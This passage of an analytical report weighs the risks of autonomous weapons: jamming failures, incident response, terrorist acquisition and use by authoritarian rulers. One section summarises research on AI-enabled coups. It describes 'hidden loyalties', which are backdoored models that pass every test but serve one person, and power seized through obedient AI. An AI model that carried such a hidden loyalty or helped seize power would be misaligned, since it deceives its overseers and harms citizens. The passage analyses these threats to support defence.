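| Continue | Finishes the delivery, but nobody can recall it | Keeps driving, safely if its own sensors are enough | Keeps choosing and attacking targets |
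| Return | Flies home, or to a false home if someone is spoofing it | Stays in traffic all the way to the depot | Carries a live warhead back over its own side |
| Land or wait | May land beside the person jamming it | Blocks the road unless it can pull over | Circles until its fuel runs low, then needs another rule |
| Disable itself | Falls on whatever is below | Loses control if it is still moving | Crashes, and the enemy may recover it |

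Loitering weapons fail worst under attack if they are designed to continue their mission after losing contact with their operator. An enemy doesn't need to break into such a weapon, because jamming the link is enough to make a supervised weapon fully autonomous. The enemy can also choose when to jam it, for instance when it is near civilians or its own side's troops, and any resulting deaths are irreversible.

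Scharre calls this behaviour *fail-deadly*. A *fail-safe* weapon that loses contact attacks only targets a person has already approved, and doesn't use lethal force to defend itself. A *fail-dangerous* weapon follows the same rule for attacks but may use limited force in self-defence. Scharre allows that fail-deadly behaviour might sometimes carry less risk for the force using it, but it should be a rare exception. For most loitering weapons, it is best to disarm the warhead and come down in a place chosen in advance, even though the owner loses the weapon.

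A road vehicle that has to stop should keep driving on its own sensors to the nearest place where it can pull over, and then unlock its doors, because stopping immediately can trap passengers and block traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that when the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some passengers couldn't open the doors and others were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Stranded cars cause problems whatever the reason they stopped. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars with flat batteries blocked traffic in San Francisco.

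A delivery drone should usually return if it can navigate without satellites. The Iranian engineer's unproven account of the RQ-170's capture describes an attack on a drone's automatic return. If the drone can't confirm its position, it should land at the nearest safe site it can recognise by camera. The person jamming it might get the parcel, but that is better than the drone falling on a pedestrian.

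### Keeping a failure from reaching every copy

An owner can run different software on different parts of a fleet. In the earlier example of a shared flaw, all 50 machines failed together once a century. If the fleet is instead split into two groups of 25, each running an independent version, each version might have the same 1% yearly chance of such a flaw. A group of 25 would then fail about once in 50 years, and all 50 machines would fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. The average number of failures is unchanged, so the only benefit is that the worst case becomes rarer.

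The versions are rarely independent. Two programs may use the same library or the same AI model, and separate teams can make the same mistake. Two versions also cost more to maintain and give an attacker two programs to search for flaws. Using two versions makes most sense where losing the whole fleet would be much more than twice as bad as losing half.

A staged release gives new software to a few machines first. If a flaw shows up once in 1,000 flights, 20 drones that each make ten flights a day have a 63% chance of revealing it within five days. This works well for accidental flaws, but an attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until every drone has the update before using it. A staged release also delays an urgent repair for most of the fleet, so the owner may have to shorten the trial when attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes.

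AI agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory need the same treatment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes freezing each change, testing it on cases not used to produce it, and trying it on a small scale before making it permanent. Lonkar has tested the statistics in simulation but not on a real agent.

If the trial goes badly, the owner can restore a snapshot of the earlier configuration. The owner should store snapshots where the system can't alter or delete them, and keep several old ones because an attacker may have been inside the system for months before anyone noticed.

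### After a suspected compromise

The first step is to halt every copy that could share the weakness, including those that still seem normal. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). For vehicles on the road, halting should mean finishing the current trip safely and taking no new passengers, since an abrupt stop could do more harm than the suspected flaw. A fleet split between two software versions may be able to keep half its machines running if only one version has the flaw.

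An owner is right to stop a system that could kill people, even if the attacker wants the fleet grounded, but should have a substitute ready, such as human drivers or an older weapon.

AI can speed up the response. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that detects an intruder in a computer network and recommends which machines to isolate, but needs a person's approval to act. The median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds, which leaves the person only a few seconds to think. Hossain's volunteers took 33 seconds with the best screen and still made many mistakes. Quick approval is reasonable for isolating an office computer, which someone can reconnect, but not for isolating a computer that controls a hospital's equipment.

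The owner should next preserve the evidence, before repairing anything. Switching a computer off can erase its working memory, and restoring a snapshot can overwrite the attacker's changes. If the machine poses no immediate danger, the owner should disconnect it from the network and copy its memory, software and logs before shutting it down. The logs are more useful if the compromised system could not alter them. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' design keeps an unalterable record of each decision, the state of the network at the time and the software version that made the decision.

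Investigators then have to establish how the failure happened and who caused it. How it happened matters more for returning the system to service, because the repair has to close the route whoever used it. The software and logs can help investigators distinguish between hacking, spoofing and manipulation, and rule out an operator's mistake. Identifying the person responsible often takes much longer. Attackers can plant clues that point to someone else, so a government could accuse the wrong country and start the conflict that the attacker wanted.

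The owner should tell those affected without waiting to identify the culprit, so that people whose data has leaked can change their passwords and other owners of the same model can halt theirs. If a weapon has struck another country's forces, its owner should immediately tell that government that the strike was unintended and that the remaining weapons have stopped. The government is more likely to believe this if it can see that the weapons have stopped. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, a delay that would be far too long after a military strike.

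Before restarting the system, the owner should reproduce the failure on an isolated copy, apply the repair and show that the same attack no longer works. If nobody can reproduce the failure, the investigators probably haven't found the cause. A team that played no part in the repair should then try variants of the attack, because the defences added to KataGo stopped the original ring attack but not its variants. The first machines to return to service should work under tighter limits than before, watched by someone who can stop them.

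## Judging the risk that terrorists obtain or build such systems

Approval buttons, halt commands and lists of forbidden targets work only if the weapon's owner wants them. A terrorist group would remove them, and might want to cause as much damage as possible. So an army deciding whether to field an autonomous weapon also has to consider whether doing so would help such a group get one.

### How the 2015 letter expected the weapons to spread

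The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter thought it would. They argued in steps:

1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
2. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power will mass-produce them cheaply.
3. Weapons that are cheap and common will sooner or later reach the black market.
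4. Terrorists, warlords and dictators will get hold of them, and use them for assassinations, for destabilizing countries or for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

The signatories concluded that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" unless governments stopped the race before it began.

Small attack drones have become cheap to produce, as predicted. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that by March 2024 Ukraine's armed forces were acquiring at least 50,000 a month for a few hundred dollars each. People piloted most of these, but armies have since gone further toward autonomy. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that selected and hit a target itself, though it relied on a map drawn by a person.

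The claim that these weapons would spread from armies to the black market is weaker. Armed groups have mostly adapted ordinary commercial drones, and armies have sometimes learned from them, as when Russia and Ukraine took up techniques that Islamic State had used first. A ban on military development would therefore leave much of these groups' supply intact. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, agreed that the world would be better without these weapons but preferred regulation to a ban (Simpson, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*).

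The comparison with the Kalashnikov is also imperfect. A rifle works for decades with little care, while an autonomous drone needs good batteries and software that recognises whatever its new owner wants to attack. However, that software can be duplicated by copying a file, whereas each additional rifle has to be manufactured.

### Three ways to get one

A group can steal or capture a military system, or receive one from a government. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) reports that al-Shabaab in Somalia and Islamic State West Africa Province, which operates around Lake Chad, have captured drones from government arsenals. Gifts from governments have mattered more than capture for the most capable weapons. The Houthi movement in Yemen has drones with an estimated range of up to 2,500 km, largely thanks to Iranian equipment and training. In late 2024, Ukrainian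 intelligence reportedly supplied about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that went on to overthrow Syria's government.

Adapting commercial drones is much more common. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, interviewed former ISWAP fighters and traced the group's drones to smugglers, arms traffickers and modified commercial models.

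A group could also take over someone else's system by hacking, spoofing or manipulating it. In the best-known early case, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, only eavesdropped. By 1997 it was reportedly intercepting unprotected video from Israeli drones, and it used what it learned to ambush a commando unit and kill 12 soldiers. There seems to be no well-documented case of terrorists taking control of another side's autonomous weapon, but that record is less reassuring now that AI has made break-ins easier.

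### What armed groups have done

Islamic State was the first terrorist group to use armed drones on a large scale, though people piloted them. According to *On the Horizon*, at its peak in 2016 or 2017 it carried out at least 60 to 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. An American general recalled 70 of its drones flying within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul, with 12 overhead at once. David Hambling writes in *Moving Targets* that the drones caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage, and that American jamming largely countered them.

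Few groups could repeat what Islamic State did. It held cities with factories and universities, recruited specialists, and bought parts from at least 16 companies in seven countries. One front company handled more than $500,000 in drone-related transactions in six months.

Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* cites 69 drone attacks between 2023 and 2025 by al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM, the busiest group in the Sahel, as recorded by the conflict monitor ACLED. Islamic State carried out about that many in a month at its peak. But drone attacks in the region have become much more frequent. Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, cites a Moroccan research centre's count of more than 30 in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, 82% of them in the last four months of that period.

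In October 2025 ISWAP attacked four Nigerian army positions at once, using armed drones and heavy firepower, and burned a barracks before troops drove its fighters back. According to Solano, five soldiers and 50 attackers died. Reuters' *Nigerian army repels drone-backed insurgent attacks* (2025) quoted an army spokesperson who mentioned wounded soldiers. Three months later ISWAP fighters briefly broke into a base at Sabon Gari while the group's drones destroyed several vehicles, according to Aaj News' *Drone-backed militants attack Nigerian army base, several soldiers dead* (2026).

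| Attack | Reported deaths | Who chose the drones' targets |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's Sahel branch, Eknewan, Niger, May 2025 | 64 soldiers | Not reported |
| JNIM, Boulikessi, Mali, June 2025 | More than 100 soldiers | Probably pilots |
| ISWAP, four positions in Nigeria, October 2025 | 5 soldiers, 50 attackers | Probably pilots |
| ISWAP, Sabon Gari, Nigeria, January 2026 | Several soldiers | Probably pilots |

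People probably steered these drones. The news reports don't describe how the fighters controlled them, but JNIM and ISWAP are known for adapting commercial models that a person steers by video. An AI-generated summary attached to Solano's article states that terrorist groups increasingly use autonomous drones, but it identifies no attack in which a group used one. The death tolls cover whole assaults, at least some of which involved gunmen on the ground, so they don't show how many people the drones killed.

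These attacks show that armed groups can obtain the aircraft and explosives that an autonomous weapon would also need. They don't confirm the 2015 prediction, because the signatories excluded remotely piloted drones from it.

Outside war zones, terrorists have plotted attacks but have had far less capability. GNET, a research network that studies extremism online, describes a young man sentenced in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2026 for planning an Islamic State-inspired attack on the city's Pride parade. The plan included a "bomb drone", though it is still unclear what kind.

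### What autonomy would add

The most obvious gain from autonomy is resistance to jamming. If American jamming largely defeated Islamic State's drones, a drone that needed no radio link would have been much harder to stop. But groups can also resist jamming with piloted drones. Dass reports that the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in Mali, has drones controlled through an optical fibre, which are less susceptible to jamming.

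Autonomy could also let a few people control many drones. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets one operator control up to seven. Ten operators could then control 70 drones instead of ten, but they would still need 70 drones and the explosives to arm them. The software would therefore help only groups that have more armed drones than pilots to fly them.

An attacker who doesn't have to steer the drone could be far away when it strikes, which would make escape easier. A plot that needs fewer people also has fewer who might talk to the police. Attackers can already get these advantages when the target is a building, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. Autonomy would matter more for attacks on moving targets, and above all on people whom software selects by their appearance. Such a weapon could carry out the ethnic killings the signatories warned about because,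 unlike an ordinary bomb, it could distinguish between people.

Autonomy does not make a weapon's explosion larger. Abdi Guled, a Horn of Africa analyst quoted by Dass, says that payload and weapon quality still limit how much African groups' drones can destroy. Autonomy also does not give a group money, a safe place to train or knowledge of where a target will be.

A terrorist group that uses drones with no radio link could lose footage it values for propaganda. Islamic State used drone footage to recruit followers and exaggerate its strength. A drone without a link sends back no video, so the group may have nothing to show unless somebody films the strike from elsewhere.

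### Whether terrorists would choose them

Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer simple weapons that they know will work. Their best evidence is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had hundreds of millions of dollars and included trained scientists. It spent years on biological weapons, but its attempts to use them are not known to have killed anybody. It also bought remote-controlled helicopters to spray chemicals, but crashed them in trials. In March 1995 its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin injured thousands and killed 14 people, one of whom died 25 years later. The following month an American extremist with far less money used a truck bomb to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City.

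In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) also doubts that change will be sudden and expects AI mainly to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning.

The usual reply is that terrorists can accept weapons no army would use. Suppose a drone's software picks the wrong person four times in ten. An army that has to distinguish soldiers from civilians couldn't lawfully use it, but a group that wants to kill anyone in a crowd would hardly count those as errors. The group could therefore adopt the technology earlier than a responsible army.

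This reply is right about errors in choosing a target but not about other failures. Even an indiscriminate group needs a weapon that takes off, reaches the crowd and doesn't explode in the workshop. *On the Horizon* cites an unconfirmed 2004 report that six Hamas members were killed while building an explosive drone.

Aum's example is also less reassuring than it seems, because the cult had to master difficult production by itself, whereas a group today could start with working aircraft and software made by others. Aum kept trying for years despite its failures, which suggests that some groups want exotic weapons for reasons other than reliability.

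Newer evidence comes from interviews with former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study included 57 interviews with 27 people, and that adoption was much faster and more systematic than earlier analysts had suggested. Both factions, including ISWAP, used commercial chatbots to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders allowed only trusted, trained operators to use the chatbots.

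That weakens the claim that such groups are slow to try new technology. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because a chatbot costs little and needs no workshop. Former members also can't easily know how much the advice improved an attack. But bad technical judgment was one of Aum's problems, and a chatbot could make a similar group more competent by improving its judgment. Broekaert and Clarke, two terrorism scholars who have written about the limits of alarm over Islamic State and AI, still think AI could augment various weapons systems.

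The first terrorist attack with a drone that chooses its own target will probably come from a group with territory or a government sponsor, and will probably use a system that someone else developed. A single attack with a stockpile of drones is more plausible than a long campaign, which would need the kind of supply network Islamic State had. A lone attacker could easily buy a drone but would struggle to arm it.

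### Why the spread is hard to reverse

Unlike designs and software, drones have to be replaced because they crash and their batteries wear out. By one estimate, Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, so an army or terrorist group that can't buy replacements will soon run short.

Suppose 50 military units and contractors hold copies of a targeting program, and each has a 1% chance a year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape in ten years is

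1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Unlike a missile, an autonomous weapon's software can be copied, so after a single leak it can reach every group that wants it. An army can lose its software just by using it, as with the Russian drones that came down in Zaporizhzhia with unencrypted computers. Encrypting the software and having the drone erase it after a failed mission would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

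Once a developer publishes a model's *weights* (its learned parameters), anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer without the developer's permission or knowledge. A company that finds a terrorist using its chatbot can close the account, although former Boko Haram members described using several accounts. It can't cut off someone who is running downloaded weights. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anybody switch to it, and users can train the old one further to remove its safeguards.

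Waiting to publish a model has option value here too, because nobody can undo publication. This is a strong argument against publishing a model trained specifically to select people for attack, since the public would lose little if it stayed secret. Withholding every vision model would be hard to justify on these grounds, because the same software can find survivors after an earthquake or help detect hostile drones.

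Software doesn't supply all the skill a group needs, however. Dass cites a UN report that 13 Islamic State trainers travelled from the Middle East to the Lake Chad area in late 2024 to help with drones. JNIM's drone activity also increased after an officer linked to another group's drone operations joined it that year. Arresting people like these can slow a group down even when nobody can withdraw the files it uses from circulation.

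### Which countermeasures work

*Stockpile security* addresses theft and capture, but not deliberate transfers by governments, and there is little evidence on how well it works. A locked armoury is not enough when attackers can overrun the whole base, as ISWAP has done. At least 31 African countries now have military drones, so there are more stockpiles to protect. An army should keep few autonomous weapons at bases that might be overrun, and prefer ones that stop working unless their authorization is regularly renewed.

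*Controls on components* have a poor record of keeping parts from states. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research examined four Iranian-made drones recovered in Ukraine and found 495 components from more than 70 manufacturers. American companies made 82% of the components. Two later drones, built in Russia, contained 12 components made after Russia's full-scale invasion began. If sanctions on Russia and Iran didn't keep out ordinary electronics, export rules are unlikely to keep a few small computers from a determined terrorist group.

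A terrorist group has fewer buyers and front companies than a state, though, and every purchase can leave a record, which is why investigators could trace Islamic State's suppliers. But the US Treasury blacklisted the front company only in 2018, two years after the transactions and after Islamic State had lost Mosul. Controls seem more useful for finding networks than for stopping deliveries, and investigators have to act on the records much faster to prevent an attack.

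*Registration and flight restrictions* mostly affect people who intend to obey them. DW's *Nigeria* (2025) reported in April that Nigerian authorities had banned drone flying, but ISWAP attacked with drones that October. In the United States, unauthorized drones entered the restricted airspace above stadiums during National Football League games 67 times in the 2018 season and 2,845 times in 2023. Better detection explains some of that rise, but the ban doesn't keep drones out. Nearly all of those flights were presumably careless rather than hostile, which makes a hostile one harder to pick out. Registration can help police quickly identify the harmless owners. Manufacturers can also program drones to stay out of certain areas, but this does little against someone who builds a drone or replaces its software.

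*Counter-drone defence* has the best evidence, most of it from war. By Ukraine's count, Russia launched 188 long-range drones on 26 November 2024. The defenders shot down or jammed 76 and diverted 95 by spoofing their satellite navigation, so 17, or 9%, got through. Spoofing would not have worked on drones that navigate by camera. If all 95 had navigated that way and no other defence had stopped them, 112 drones, or 60%, would have got through.

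Defenders in the Sahel have much less equipment than those in Ukraine. ACLED recorded at least 89 incidents in which JNIM used drones, and at least five others in which its drones crashed or were intercepted. Failed flights probably go unreported more often, so the true interception rate may be higher, but it is still far below Ukraine's. Jammers would help in the Sahel now, while most of the drones have pilots. They would be a poor investment as the only defence, because jamming can be useless against drones that are autonomous or controlled through optical fibre.

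Hambling, quoted in the Combating Terrorism Center's introduction to his article, sees no single good solution to drones even on the battlefield, and thinks defence is harder in peacetime, when people are less ready and rules may forbid them to engage a drone. Shooting one down above a crowd could hurt the people below. Roofs, netting and a plan for moving people indoors protect against a drone no matter what steers it. They can't protect everyone at a parade, where the best chance is to catch the attacker before launch. *On the Horizon* describes arming a commercial drone as a key hurdle for individuals and a step that can alert investigators, and an attacker would still have to arm an autonomous drone.

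## Judging the risk of use by authoritarian regimes

Unlike a terrorist group, which might have to steal or assemble autonomous systems, a government can order them from a manufacturer and already has the authority to police its population with them. The main worry is that these systems would replace the soldiers, police officers and officials on whom every ruler depends. No ruler can disperse a million demonstrators alone, and any of these people may refuse an order or stall. With enough machines built to obey their owner, a ruler could do things that people would have refused to do, including getting rid of everyone able to remove the ruler.

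This argument holds only if refusals have restrained rulers, if machines can do most of the work of the people who might refuse, and if power gained this way would be hard to take back.

### When soldiers and police refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out, which he denied. The soldiers mostly held back, 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their duties only passively.

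A single refusal can also fail if the ruler has time to find somebody more willing. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his army against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government replaced him and sent his army anyway, along with others, and in June the troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Suppose an unlawful order needs ten commanders to obey, the ruler can't replace any of them in time, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real commanders watch each other, so a refusal may encourage others to refuse and an arrest may deter them, but the ruler's chances still improve as the order depends on fewer people.

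The best-known statistics come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The article also recorded whether security forces had defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in obedience. Among campaigns that the government met with violence, defections multiplied the odds of success by about 4.4. Leaving aside partial successes, that would raise a 25% chance of winning to about 60%.

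Some of the link between defections and success may exist because campaigns that are winning attract defectors. The count includes defections up to the end of a campaign, and soldiers are more willing to desert a ruler who is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolence to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. In many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, the people who changed loyalties were civilians and officials. A ruler who automated only the army could therefore still face refusals from them.

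### Problems with the campaign data

Critics have since found serious weaknesses in the comparison of nonviolent with violent campaigns. The data probably omit many nonviolent failures, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged, because historians may never record a movement that the police crush in its first week, while they usually record a guerrilla war.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight main regressions in the book that grew out of the article and got the same estimates. In three of them, however, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, although the printed table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote in the book, those marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants together. In simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main findings. Dworschak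 also cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 South American campaigns missing from the original data. Eleven were nonviolent, and three of those had succeeded, which is about the success rate of violent campaigns in the original data. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They conclude that *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) misreported some results in its own favour, and that the data give no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. The book now comes with an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, dated April 2026.

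The 53% and 26% are therefore a poor guide to what a protest movement should expect. The finding about defections comes from the same data, but the missing cases probably make the link between defection and success look weaker than it is. When a government crushes a movement early, its forces have presumably obeyed, so including those cases would add failures without defections. The statistics can't prove that refusal brings governments down, but together with cases such as Seoul they make it reasonable to treat refusal as a real but unreliable check.

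### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes mainly from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. Police in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest there. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

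It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists got round this by using the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether one also happens locally, and the police can't choose the weather. The question was then whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it in places whose police already had more facial recognition. With all the study's controls, the estimate was

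effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.95 − 0.27 × S,

where S is the police's earlier facial-recognition purchases, in standard deviations above the average. At S = 0 the effect is 0.95, and at S = 1 it is 0.68, a reduction of 28%. The standard error implies that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 54%, and in two of the four versions of the analysis the result misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The purchases seem to have reduced unrest, but by how much is very uncertain.

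Other results make the explanation more believable. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the finding doesn't just reflect well-run local governments. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest effectively, but cameras with facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by at least half. Still, the police didn't buy the technology at random, so something else about those prefectures could explain part of the difference. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

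Two of the findings are relevant to refusal. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Surveillance can also weaken the check without replacing any soldiers. If people stay at home because a camera might recognise them, there is no protest that officers or soldiers could refuse to break up.

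But facial recognition only identifies people, and officers still have to make the arrests. The study, which covers purchases up to 2019, is not evidence that machines have taken over that work.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that is more capable than people at most kinds of work. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use it to take over a country, including an established democracy.

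The simplest way is to replace people openly. A head of government could fill the armed forces and ministries with AI systems that take orders only from the leader, and would then need no human supporters for a coup. This could happen gradually and for ordinary reasons, since each replacement might save money or lives. If the Korean commanders' testimony is accurate, soldiers who followed the president's orders exactly would have emptied the chamber before the vote, as machines might have done.

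A *hidden loyalty* is harder to notice. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve his or her interests when an opportunity arose. This is a backdoor that serves a person's interests instead of producing a fixed response. An army might buy thousands of robots containing it. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and removing the original model would no longer eliminate it.

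Davidson and colleagues also worry about *exclusive access*, where only a few officials or executives can use a model far better than any other at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. Those people could use it to gain power step by step, while anyone who would normally oppose them would have nothing comparable.

Of the abilities on that list, hacking is already well advanced, as the results from the Zero Energy network show. There is less evidence that hidden loyalties are feasible. A loyalty that lasts for years, and can judge what would help its owner in situations nobody foresaw, is far harder to build than the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. But a plotter wouldn't need it in every machine. Coup leaders have often succeeded with a few units in the capital, once everyone else believed they would win.

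### What a ruler would still need people for

Authoritarian regimes repressed people long before AI, and they can still do so without autonomous systems. East Germany's secret police watched the population closely for decades with paper files, but this took many people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 100,000 informers. When about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not open fire, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

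Autonomous systems still depend on people to repair drones, replace batteries, run data centres and supply chips, and all of these people can refuse. Their refusal can constrain a ruler in the long run, but it may come too late. A soldier's refusal takes effect immediately, whereas a strike by technicians may take weeks to ground a fleet that the ruler may need for only one night. Technicians are also fewer and easier to watch than an army, and someone who services a motor may never learn what the drone did.

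A ruler also has reasons to distrust the machines. Many dictators divide their forces so that no single commander can overthrow them, and an army running on one company's software would undo that precaution. A foreign government would have strong reason to plant a backdoor in the software, and the ruler is no better than any other buyer at finding one. Replacing people with AI also removes those who could restrain it if it disobeyed. Cautious rulers may hold back for these reasons, but one who expects to lose power soon has much less to lose by trying.

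The strongest reason against a general ban is defence. A democracy facing an invasion may need autonomous weapons to avoid being conquered by an authoritarian regime, even if it fears that the same weapons could help its own government become one. It can reduce this conflict by considering how each system could be used at home. An interceptor that only hits incoming missiles is of little use against a demonstration, while a small armed drone that recognises people could be used against invaders or demonstrators. A legislature has good reason to approve the interceptor readily and to demand much stronger controls on the drone.

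### How long such power could last

Every dictatorship so far has depended on people who could end it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column, a judgement about machines loyal to the ruler, does not come from Svolik.

| How they lost power | Number | Could obedient machines prevent it? |
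|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | Often, unless an insider controls the machines |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Often |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Sometimes |
| Assassination | 20 | Sometimes |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Only as far as other weapons could |

More than two-thirds of overthrown authoritarian rulers were removed by their own associates. A ruler who replaced generals with machines would therefore guard against the most common threat, which mass surveillance of ordinary citizens does little to prevent. But whoever administers the machines could still carry out a coup by changing whose orders the machines follow.

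Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of falling make a large difference to its chance of lasting a lifetime. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of surviving for 50 years. If obedient machines reduced the yearly chance to 1%, its chance of surviving that long would be about 61%. Two generations could live under such a regime, although the machines would not make its power permanent, since rulers die and can lose wars.

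The Chinese data suggest one way state control could reinforce itself. In the two years after winning a first contract from police in a prefecture with recent unrest, facial-recognition companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some were for the government and some for commercial customers. Protest led the police to buy the technology, and their purchases helped pay for better versions that they could then buy. Beraja and colleagues note that this cycle isn't inevitable, because autocracies also discourage innovation, for example by seizing successful companies.

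### Safeguards when the owner is the threat

Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that won't help anyone seize power illegally. A military system, for example, might refuse to act against its own country's parliament, courts or polling stations. This would preserve some of the check that soldiers now provide by being able to refuse orders. It could be more dependable because every copy would refuse, but anyone able to retrain the model could remove the refusal from all of them. The rule offers little protection in an established dictatorship, where the ruler controls the developers. It works best in a democracy that adopts it before a crisis and prevents any single official from changing it.

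Machines may also refuse lawful orders. An enemy who knew the rule for refusing could disable an army by manipulating its machines into treating lawful orders as unlawful, for instance by falsely announcing that the government had fallen. A short list of forbidden actions is harder to exploit than a general instruction to judge whether each order is lawful. The list would miss many abuses, but so would a soldier with no legal training.

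Under *divided control*, the system could require separate approval from the executive and from a court or legislative committee before anyone used it inside the country. Each body would hold its own key, and the safeguard wouldn't rely on the machine's judgement. It works only while the keyholders are independent, because a president who appoints all of them effectively has every key. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through the whole state.

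Independent audits are the main defense against hidden loyalties. As with any backdoor, auditors have to examine how the model was made as well as how it behaves. Such an audit would catch a careless plotter and force a careful one to recruit accomplices, who might reveal the plot. Audits don't help when a ruler has openly demanded the model's loyalty.

*Export limits* could keep surveillance technology from governments that can't make their own, but companies in several countries already sell it. *AI-tocracy* drew on a list of surveillance deals in 75 countries, with sellers in Germany and Israel as well as China. It found that a police contract after unrest roughly tripled the likelihood that a Chinese company would begin exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely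 than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in imports from the United States. American or European limits would therefore miss many of the sales that matter most. The limits can still deny a regime the best equipment or the engineers who maintain it, but they need to apply before a sale, because software already running on a police force's own computers is hard to recall.

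A legislature that is unsure about automating its police has a reason to wait, because it can still automate them later, whereas a mistake could remove the legislature itself and leave it unable to reverse the decision.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Suppliers can also restrict what their customers do, but a government customer may resist, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's terms for national security work prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court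 opinion. In March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days.

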